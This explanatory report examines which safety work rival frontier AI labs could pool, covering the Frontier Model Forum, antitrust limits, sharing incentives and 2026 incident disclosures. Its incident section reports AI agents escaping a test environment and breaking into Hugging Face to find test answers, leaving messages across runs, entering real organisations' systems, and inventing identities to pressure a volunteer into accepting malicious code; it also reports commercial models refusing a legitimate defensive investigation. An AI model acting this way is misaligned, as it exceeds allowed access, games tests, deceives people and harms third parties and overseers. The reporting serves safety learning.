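# Which Frontier AI Work Rival Labs Could Pool Without Merging

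## What do frontier AI labs hold that they might share?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They compete hard for customers and researchers, but they face many of the same dangers, from thieves who want to copy their models to users who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Each lab pays for its own protection, so the labs duplicate much of their safety work. Pooling is any arrangement in which separately owned firms exchange, jointly fund or jointly use a resource.

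The frontier moves, and lawmakers and industry define it differently. Lawmakers set thresholds for the number of operations used in training: 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that four of the developers founded in 2023, instead compares models with one another. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. A lab can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum chose this loose test to bring in more firms with something to contribute.

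### From training to release

Pretraining comes first. The developer sets up a very large array of numbers, random at the start, and a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. The developer then runs the program on an enormous collection of writing, computer code and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragments more probable. After enough rounds, the program can write grammatical prose, recall facts and solve problems. The numbers a model learns in training are called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the lab that made it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines.

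The lab also gains a training recipe, which consists of the data, architecture (the layout of the computations), settings, training tasks and order of steps it uses to produce a model. Part of the recipe is recorded in code and documents, and part is what staff remember about which experiments failed. An outsider who gets the weights has one finished model, but one who gets the recipe and has the chips to carry it out can make a similar model and then try to improve on it.

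Later training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. The lab shows the model examples of good answers, rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and sets it tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a test. Much of the way the model responds, including its refusal of dangerous requests, comes from this stage. This training changes the weights again and adds steps to the recipe.

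By this point the lab also has research findings, such as which kinds of reward teach a model to cheat. Some come from interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A researcher might look for the pattern of activity that appears when a model gives an answer that its own information suggests is false. This work usually requires the weights, because customers see only the model's answers, not the computations behind them.

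Then the lab tests the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether a model can give practical help when a virus experiment goes wrong. It has 322 questions, including original photographs and micrographs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). After testing, the lab holds the questions, the scoring software and the results. It could share the questions and software with a rival with little concern about its own model. The results can be more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from detailed scores where the model is strong, and an attacker could learn where it is dangerous.

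At release, most frontier labs keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model's answers. After release, the lab collects incident records on jailbreaks (prompts that get round the model's safeguards), accounts that criminals used, and attempted break-ins. Release also exposes the lab to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it copies some of the other's abilities. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but a rival that does it at industrial scale and against the owner's terms can copy part of what a model does without access to its weights. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the copy acquires abilities from the original but not its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

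Labs also hold security designs and computing capacity, neither of which belongs to a single stage. Security designs are the access rules, monitoring and network layout that keep intruders away from the weights. Computing capacity is the chips and data centres a lab uses to train models and serve customers. A lab may own these or rent them, sometimes from a company that trains competing models.

### Five forms of pooling

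After a merger, one set of shareholders owns everything, and one board can order model weights moved from one team to the other. Pooling combines less ownership and control than a merger does, and how much less depends on the form it takes.

Open publication, which lets anyone read a lab's work, including its rivals, is the loosest form of sharing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. In these documents, a developer commits to test for severe risks and take certain precautions. Publication needs no partner or contract, so it is about as far from a merger as two firms can get while still helping each other. But the publisher cannot choose its readers or take the work back.

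Labs can share material within a closed group. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's six members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, so each lab decides what to send its rivals, whereas colleagues in a merged company could open each other's files.

With joint funding, firms pool money to pay others to do the work. One example is the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's four founders set up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. A contributor gives up money and some control over how the fund spends it, but keeps full control of its own business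 and need not reveal anything about its models. The results can still be directly useful to the contributor. For example, the Forum lists the virology test among the work that the fund supported.

A shared facility is a place or machine that several labs use. The nearest existing case is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, built by the UK AI Security Institute. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in spring 2026. Because a government body owns the range, a lab can get a demanding test of its model without taking a stake in the facility. Labs that built their own facility would have to own it together, but they would share control of only that asset and still run their companies separately.

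A custodian is a third party that holds or examines something sensitive for several labs and passes on only agreed results. Outside auditors could fill this role. In December 2026 the White House said that AI labs would hire auditors to monitor model safety, with a deadline of 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If several rivals trust the same auditor, it can compare things that none of them would show the others. This is a small part of what a merged management could do, and the auditor would have no power to give the labs orders afterwards.

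Labs that stay separate are legally competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to, which complicates closer forms of cooperation. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control rules, which suggests that the labs find the current rules unclear.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Much of the existing pooling runs through one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Those six were still the members when Meserole testified on 4 June 2026. The Forum's *Publications*, a list with entries up to 31 July 2026, includes no announcement of a later member.

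The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, so it is a non-profit that serves an industry, not a charity. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its member firms fund it through fees and each supply one board member. Its operating revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is small for member companies of this size.

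The Forum has three mandates: to identify good practice in frontier safety and security and support the development of standards; to advance the underlying science; and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information about safety and security. Its main concern is large-scale danger to the public, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most problems that ordinary users complain about fall outside that focus. The mandates give the Forum no authority over what members train or when they release it.

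The Forum's most visible products are its publications. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from measuring training compute to the security of AI agents. They are public, so firms outside the Forum can use them as freely as members can.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, and to have review processes that can delay or suspend a release. They must also support outside research and commit to take part and pay for at least three years. Six of the twelve companies with published safety policies are not members: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The Forum therefore does not give those firms access to what its members exchange in private.

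A second body may soon work alongside the Forum. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the largest AI companies were creating a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies modelled it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed press reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight for it, but went ahead without that after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, and its enforcement powers are still unclear. Certifying auditors would go somewhat beyond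 the Forum's present work and would directly affect whether labs could find custodians they trust.

### From the edge of the lab to the model itself

The table lists what a lab might share, starting with the items furthest from the model itself. The order is rough, and single items can break it. For example, an incident report that includes a working jailbreak reveals more about a lab's model than an interpretability paper whose experiments used somebody else's published weights. Computing power is far down the table because a lab that trains or runs a model on shared machines has to put the weights on them, although a chip by itself reveals nothing about any model.

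| What a lab holds | What it consists of | How near it comes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Incident information | Records of misuse, jailbreaks, attempted thefts and dangerous abilities that staff noticed | Describes events around the model; often makes sense without any detail of how the model works |
| Security practices | Access rules, monitoring, network designs | Concerns the defences around the weights |
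| Tests and test facilities | Questions, scoring software, simulated networks | The tools exist apart from any model; the results describe a particular one |
| Access for outside examiners | Supervised use of a model, sometimes deeper than customers get | The examiner works on the model while the lab keeps the file |
| Safety and interpretability research | Methods, findings and software | Often comes out of the model's training or internal computations, and may help a rival build a better one |
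| Computing power | Chips, data centres and electricity | The machines hold the weights during training and use |
| Weights and training recipes | The learned numbers, and the know-how that produced them | The model itself, and the means to make its successor |

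## What makes a piece of work safe for rivals to share?

How near a piece of work comes to the model is only a rough guide to whether a lab can share it. Much also depends on who receives the work and what they can do with it. A more exact test comes from research on countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what a state such as the US or China risks when it works with its rival on AI safety. They identified four dangers:

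- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state that shares it.
- It may expose other secrets. To estimate the damage that AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
- It may give the partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

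They then rated four areas of work where states had begun to cooperate or experts had urged them to. The table gives their ratings.

| Area of work | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
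| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

### Why rules are easier to share than tests

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule on what a developer should do when a model proves too dangerous. The parties mostly write down what all of them already know, so they give little away. The main danger is political, because a participant can push for a standard that suits its own industry. A lab could likewise propose a standard that its own models already meet and a competitor's do not.

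Verification methods let one party check another's claim about an AI system or a data centre. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, an inspector who checks this claim learns only whether it is true, while one who tries to find out what data the developer used may learn something new. Bucknall and colleagues compare such limited checks to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector in a data centre may notice how the owner guards it, and a partner that helps build the checking tool could plant a flaw and later use it to fake compliance.

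Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, is harder to share because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, and software that speeds up safety research may speed up other research too. Partners who build on their existing systems may also have to describe those systems to one another. However, partners who use the same machines have a better chance of noticing what the others do with them.

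Evaluations are sensitive for different reasons. Writing a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge of such weapons, which a partner may learn from the test. A developer who wants a model with that ability can also use the test scores to track progress toward it. Some evaluations also come with techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use in its products. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of these risks.

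The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on argument rather than measurement. None is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that states should not necessarily avoid the harder areas. The risk also varies considerably within each area. For example, they see little danger in sharing Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's general program for running evaluations, although they rate both evaluations and infrastructure as harder areas. A lab therefore has to assess each item individually, using its category only as a guide to where problems might arise.

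### What changes when the rivals are companies

Sabotage is less likely between companies in the same country than between states, which have no court to turn to if a partner plants a backdoor. One US lab can sue another, and prosecutors can charge the people responsible. A lab can also set limits on use by contract before it shares anything. Commercial abuse is more likely. For example, the recipient might use a safety report to improve its own product, or learn from an incident report which customers are unhappy with the sender.

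The secrets also differ, since a lab wants to protect customer records, unreleased products and the design of its defences, whereas a state wants to protect its weapons and networks. A test for biological weapons remains sensitive even if every lab in the group is trustworthy, because each lab that receives it is another place a thief could steal it from, and one careless lab is enough to expose it.

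Companies may also care more than governments about small advantages. A government might not mind if a detail saves its rival a few weeks of work, but a lab about to launch a competing product might, since its customers can switch to whichever model is better. But companies also have business reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to safety or diplomacy. Bucknall and colleagues mention firms that work together because they fill different places in a supply chain or need their products to be compatible.

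A lab can therefore judge whether a piece of work is safe to share by asking four questions. Does the work make models in general more capable? Does it help the recipient compete? What does it reveal about the sender's customers, plans or defences? What could the recipient do with any access that comes with it?

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the extent to which a piece of safety work also makes models more capable. It can be direct, as when training on human ratings makes a model both better behaved and more useful. It can also arise because a safer model is easier to sell. A bank may refuse to use an AI agent that sometimes deletes files, but buy the same agent once its maker has fixed the problem. Developers can also end up competing to beat a difficult test, even if its designers only wanted to measure a danger.

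A leak is extra information shared with a finding, such as the training settings in an appendix, and the lab can often remove it. Spillover is part of the finding itself, so editing can't remove it. For example, if a method makes models safer by making them better at following instructions, a lab can't share the safety improvement without also sharing the improvement in following instructions.

Work is safe to share only if sharing it is safe for people outside the exchange as well as for the labs. A lab may have little self-interested reason to worry about spillover. If a shared finding improves every lab's models equally, their ranking stays the same and they all have a better product to sell, but the public may be worse off because dangerous abilities arrive sooner. Two labs could both profit by trading training tricks under the heading of safety, and a legal review might find no commercial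 secret that either regretted sharing.

### An illustrative exchange between two labs

Even when nothing in a piece of work is dangerous to the public, a lab may still refuse to share it. An imaginary case shows why. Two labs, A and B, have each found a different flaw in a common training method, and each must decide whether to tell the other. The figures are purely illustrative, in arbitrary units:

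- Receiving the other lab's finding is worth 5.
- When B uses A's finding, A gains 2, because an accident at B would hurt the whole industry.
- Preparing the finding for B costs A 1.
- The write-up also contains commercially useful details about A's training, and this leak costs A 4.

The same figures hold for B. Giving therefore changes A's position by 2 − 1 − 4 = −3, whether or not B gives back. The table shows where each lab ends up.

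| | B gives | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −3, B: 5 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A: 5, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both give, each receives 5, loses 3 and finishes 2 ahead. But A always does better by keeping quiet, because it gets 5 instead of 2 if B gives, and 0 instead of −3 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so neither gives and both finish with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

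Now suppose that A and B agree instead on a write-up that describes the flaw and how to test for it but leaves out the training data and settings. The leak falls from 4 to 0.5, so giving now changes a lab's position by 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This change in what they share changes the incentive, because each lab is now better off giving whatever its rival does. Both labs give without becoming more generous or needing anyone to enforce a bargain, and each finishes 5.5 ahead.

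With the other figures fixed, the outcome depends on how much each lab loses through the leak. If the loss is less than 1, each lab gains by giving. If it is between 1 and 6, both would gain from an exchange, but each is tempted to withhold its own work. If it is above 6, even a guaranteed exchange leaves both worse off, so they are right to refuse it.

The 5 does not affect A's decision to give, because B receives that benefit and A cannot collect it. A regulator who wants labs to share will therefore achieve little by proving how useful their findings would be to rivals. The regulator would do more by reducing the leak, paying for the preparation, or showing each lab how much an accident elsewhere would hurt it.

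However, if editing makes the write-up so vague that B can prevent only a quarter as many accidents with it, A's gain from B's use falls from 2 to 0.5. Sharing then leaves A worse off (0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1), so A again keeps the finding to itself. The best candidates for sharing are findings that remain useful after the lab has removed the sensitive parts.

In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The US had an interest in avoiding an accidental Soviet launch. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could share the designs because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. Much of what AI labs know is harder to share without revealing secrets.

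### Free-riding

A free rider takes from a pool without contributing to it. In the original two-lab example, a lab that keeps quiet while its rival shares gets 5, the best result in the table. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2019 passage in which Amanda Askell and colleagues described the same problem on a larger scale. They called a race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off cooperating but each believes that it is in its own interest not to.

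Free-riding can also stop labs from paying for something that contains no secrets. Suppose a new test costs 10 to build and is worth 6 to each of four labs. No lab will build it alone, since it would lose 4. If the four split the cost equally, each pays 2.5 and gains 3.5. But each would rather let the other three pay and get the test for free. A binding agreement to contribute solves this, and the Frontier Model Forum's requirement that members commit to pay for at least three years works partly in this way.

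A closed group can also exclude firms that contribute nothing, but its members then lose any benefit from those firms using the work. In the two-lab example, A gains 2 when its rival uses the finding, so A loses that 2 if it shuts the rival out. When a finding takes little effort to share and reveals little about its maker, the labs do better by letting free riders have it. Exclusion makes more sense for work that takes substantial resources to produce or reveals a good deal about its maker, since members may otherwise stop contributing.

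Another remedy, for labs that deal with one another repeatedly, is to stop sharing with a rival that stops sharing with them. With the original figures and the leak at 4, a lab that keeps quiet gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that goes on sharing gets 2 in every round. If there is at least a 60% chance of another round each time, the exchange lasts at least 2.5 rounds on average, so sharing earns at least 5 and is no worse than keeping quiet.

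That remedy works only if each lab can tell when the other has broken the deal. A lab can easily see that a rival has released a model early, but it may never learn that the rival found a serious flaw and said nothing. Anthropic attached a similar condition to a much larger commitment in 2026. According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, the company said it expected to slow down or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

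### Leaders and followers

Real labs, unlike the two in the example, are often unequal. Suppose A is well ahead. B's findings are worth only 1 to A, because A has already made most of them, and A loses 6 from the leak, because B can use the details to catch up. Even if B is certain to give something back, A finishes with 1 + 2 − 1 − 6 = −4. B would gladly make the exchange, but no promise from B can make it worthwhile for A. If a better write-up cuts the loss from the leak to 0.5, however, A gains 0.5 by giving even if B sends nothing in return.

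Bucknall and colleagues make the same point about states, arguing that a leading state may refuse to cooperate if the work would help its rival close the gap. But a leading lab also has reasons to share. It may have the most customers to lose if an accident at another company turns the public against AI, so the 2 in the example may be larger for the leader than for any other lab.

Followers have more reason to take risks. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab wants to develop AI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. A lab trying to catch up may be glad to receive safety findings but slow to report its own accidents. Still, a lab that trails in one field can lead in another. The lab with the second-best model may have the best biosecurity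 tests, which would give it something to offer the leader.

### What competition law rules out

The two-lab example leaves out customers, whom an agreement can harm even when it suits both labs. US antitrust law exists largely to prevent this. Felstead considers it delicate for labs to exchange future prices, planned release dates, product strategies or data about particular customers, because rivals who know these things can compete less hard without any formal deal. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are worse, since courts usually treat them as illegal whatever the motive. A joint promise to delay a model could count as a restriction on output even if its purpose is safety. By contrast, Felstead thinks incident reports and tests of one another's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns. A lab can probably tell a rival about a new jailbreak, but it should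 leave out the launch date of the model that fixes it. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that two senators introduced in July, makes a similar distinction. It would protect good-faith exchanges about listed security risks, but not exchanges of price or cost information, and it would require labs to notify the Justice Department before they coordinated a delay.

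The labs disagree about how much legal help they need. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for official guidance on what safety coordination existing law permits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that December and had issued none on AI security by August 2026. The article was written by people at an institute that advised on the Senate bill and supports it. OpenAI seems less worried. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with the other two labs on safety. The two positions are compatible, because guidance explains the law whereas a waiver suspends part of it. But a few days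 before Lehane spoke, Anthropic's chief executive had gone further and asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, speaking personally, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many of them wanted guidance. Legal uncertainty is already limiting cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, because of antitrust concerns.

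## What can labs tell each other about incidents and attacks?

A lab that discovers a new jailbreak or an attempted theft can usually warn its rivals without showing them how its model works. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a private channel for such warnings since signing an agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information that members may exchange.

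| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Suspected attackers, their routes of attack, technical traces they leave |
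| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting without human direction |

Suppose Lab A finds that people have used a certain prompt to make its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The prompt is a vulnerability, the people who used it are a threat, and the model's ability to give correct instructions is a capability of concern. Lab B can act on the vulnerability and the threat immediately, by blocking the prompt and looking for the same people among its own users. Information about the capability is more commercially sensitive, because B would learn what A's model can do.

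Only member firms receive this information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, designing evaluations and fixing flaws in a firm's own systems. The limit is meant to stop one firm from using another's warning to compete, but it is hard to police. An engineer who has read how a rival's model fails will still know it when working on their own firm's next product. Members may also use what they learn to create training data that closes known safety gaps, and a model with fewer gaps is easier to sell. The limit matters least for material with little commercial value, such as the technical traces an attacker leaves.

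### What the members have exchanged

Before the members signed, the Forum tested the idea by alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users, which the two companies were publishing anyway. The exchanges have since become more substantial. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is especially useful because B can run all of it against its own model, see which prompts work and fix those weaknesses without telling A the results.

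The Forum has also used the shared material to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either honest research or an attack. The guidance covers biology and cybersecurity and comes with datasets for testing how models respond. Some of the tools the Forum hopes to distribute are too sensitive to publish, so it wants a trusted way to share them with firms outside its membership and plans to start with other frontier AI companies.

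Outsiders cannot tell how well the channel works. The Forum reports that the exchanges led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no example of an attack that a warning stopped. Its progress update does not state the number of warnings, the typical delay between discovery and warning, or any penalty for a member that withholds information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, also found it unclear how exactly the agreement is implemented and used.

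In June 2026 Meserole told Congress that such channels should favour useful warnings over volume, since too many technical notices can hide an urgent one. That is a good reason not to judge the scheme by the number of messages alone. For now, the evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum, which runs it. But the Forum could publish how many warnings led a recipient to change something, and how long warnings took to arrive, without revealing their contents.

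### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, mostly about dangers that have not yet caused harm.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold, usually because the law requires it.
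- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often under time pressure.

If a thief tries to copy a lab's weights, the security team responds by shutting the thief out. The lab then reports the attempt to a regulator if the law requires it, and it shares information when it tells other labs what to watch for.

The Frontier Model Forum's channel is only for sharing, and the Forum stated in slides for a May 2026 workshop that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. If members had to report everything they discussed, they would soon discuss less, because firms hold back if they fear that candour will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial loss. Meserole raised a related worry, asking for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that a lab had volunteered to a government agency. The drawback of a purely voluntary channel is that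 no authority checks whether members have left out something important.

### Warnings about distillation

Distillation gave the labs an early reason to use the channel. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models in violation of their terms of service.

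The Forum's accounts of the agreement do not list the signals members exchange about distillation, but the threats category would let them pass on suspected actors, methods and technical traces. For example, A might describe a group of accounts that sends huge numbers of similar requests and appears to have one owner. B could then look for the same pattern in its own records. B would learn a good deal about the copier from this description, but very little about A's model.

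The labs also have a commercial reason to share warnings about copiers. If A blocks a copier but B does not, the copier can train on B's model instead and still release a product that competes with both. A therefore gains when B acts on the warning. In the two-lab example from the previous section, this means that the leak is small and the sender benefits greatly from its rival's use of the information, so each lab does better by sharing, whether or not the other shares. The sender also has nothing to be ashamed of, because it is the victim.

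That makes distillation a weak test of whether labs will cooperate for the public's sake. Preventing it also serves the public, since copied models lack the original's safeguards, but the labs would have had reason to cooperate anyway.

The legal position is less clear than the commercial one. Meserole asked for guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

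### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the labs had to decide what to say about their own accidents. Three incidents happened during tests of how well AI agents (models that use tools to carry out many steps by themselves) can perform cyberattacks. In each case the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When those affected heard from the tester or lab | When the public learned |
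|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July for two of the three | 30 July |
| Agents in a UK government test targeted real people and organisations | 25–28 July | The testers, 28 July | Before publication, in GitHub's case | 4 August |

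OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in before the company knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release.

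Other labs needed to know that agents could escape an environment their makers believed secure, and that agents in separate test runs could leave messages for one another and build on each other's progress. They also needed to know that impossible tasks had contributed to the behaviour, so they could check their own tests for them. OpenAI could tell them all this without revealing its weights or training recipe.

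The public learned of OpenAI's role ten days after the break-in began, but OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. According to its technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, eight weeks before the announcement. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found evidence of a serious compromise of an internal system and took it offline. Cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

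OpenAI did send one prompt private warning, on 6 July, to the maker of some supporting software about a flaw that the agents had used. Software companies have a long-established routine for such flaws, in which the finder tells the maker and the maker issues a fix. But when a model finds and uses access it should not have reached, there is no patch to issue, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). The information that rivals needed most, about how the agents behaved, therefore had no obvious route to them.

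The labs could also learn from the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to a model whose weights anyone can download, and complained to the companies whose models had refused. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models.

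OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic to search 141,006 past test runs for similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. Irregular, an outside company, had provided the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the environment had a working internet connection, although Claude had been instructed that it had none. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

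Anthropic's response to OpenAI's accident is the best evidence that accident reports are worth sharing. After reading about the accident, Anthropic checked its own records and within three days found problems that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The causes were different, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment whereas Claude found an open path, but the cases were similar enough that Anthropic knew where to look.

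Anthropic then turned its experience into rules for outside testers, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is closed, and check that the task can be solved. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment, which may be false. They should also monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes beyond the agreed limits. Another lab can adopt such rules with little effort and learns almost nothing about Claude from them.

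The third incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

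AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was common practice, so other testers needed to know that doing so was no longer safe. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It privately told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and published an account a week after the discovery.

Anthropic may have missed a chance to warn AISI. It identified its three incidents on 24 July, the day before the unsanctioned actions at AISI began. Its account mentions private notices to Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but no early warning to others testing its models. Such a warning might have led AISI to watch its runs more closely. It might also have made no difference, because AISI knew its agents were online and OpenAI's announcement had already been public for four days.

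Many of those who needed a warning were outside the Forum. OpenAI could have used the private channel to tell Anthropic about the early signs, since the agreement lists acting without human direction as an example of a capability of concern. But the channel does not include Hugging Face, Irregular or AISI. Public disclosure reached all of them, though it also revealed to potential attackers what such agents could do.

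However, publishing an account of an incident does not guarantee that others will act on its lesson. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during another outside evaluation, in which agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. By then, the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had been public for more than two months.

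### What makes people report in aviation

Airlines faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge as it approached Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same ridge on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

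The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the job of receiving the reports. The result, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, still runs today. Several features encourage people to use it:

- NASA has no power to punish a pilot.
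- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it passes on the lessons.
- The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.
- A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way.
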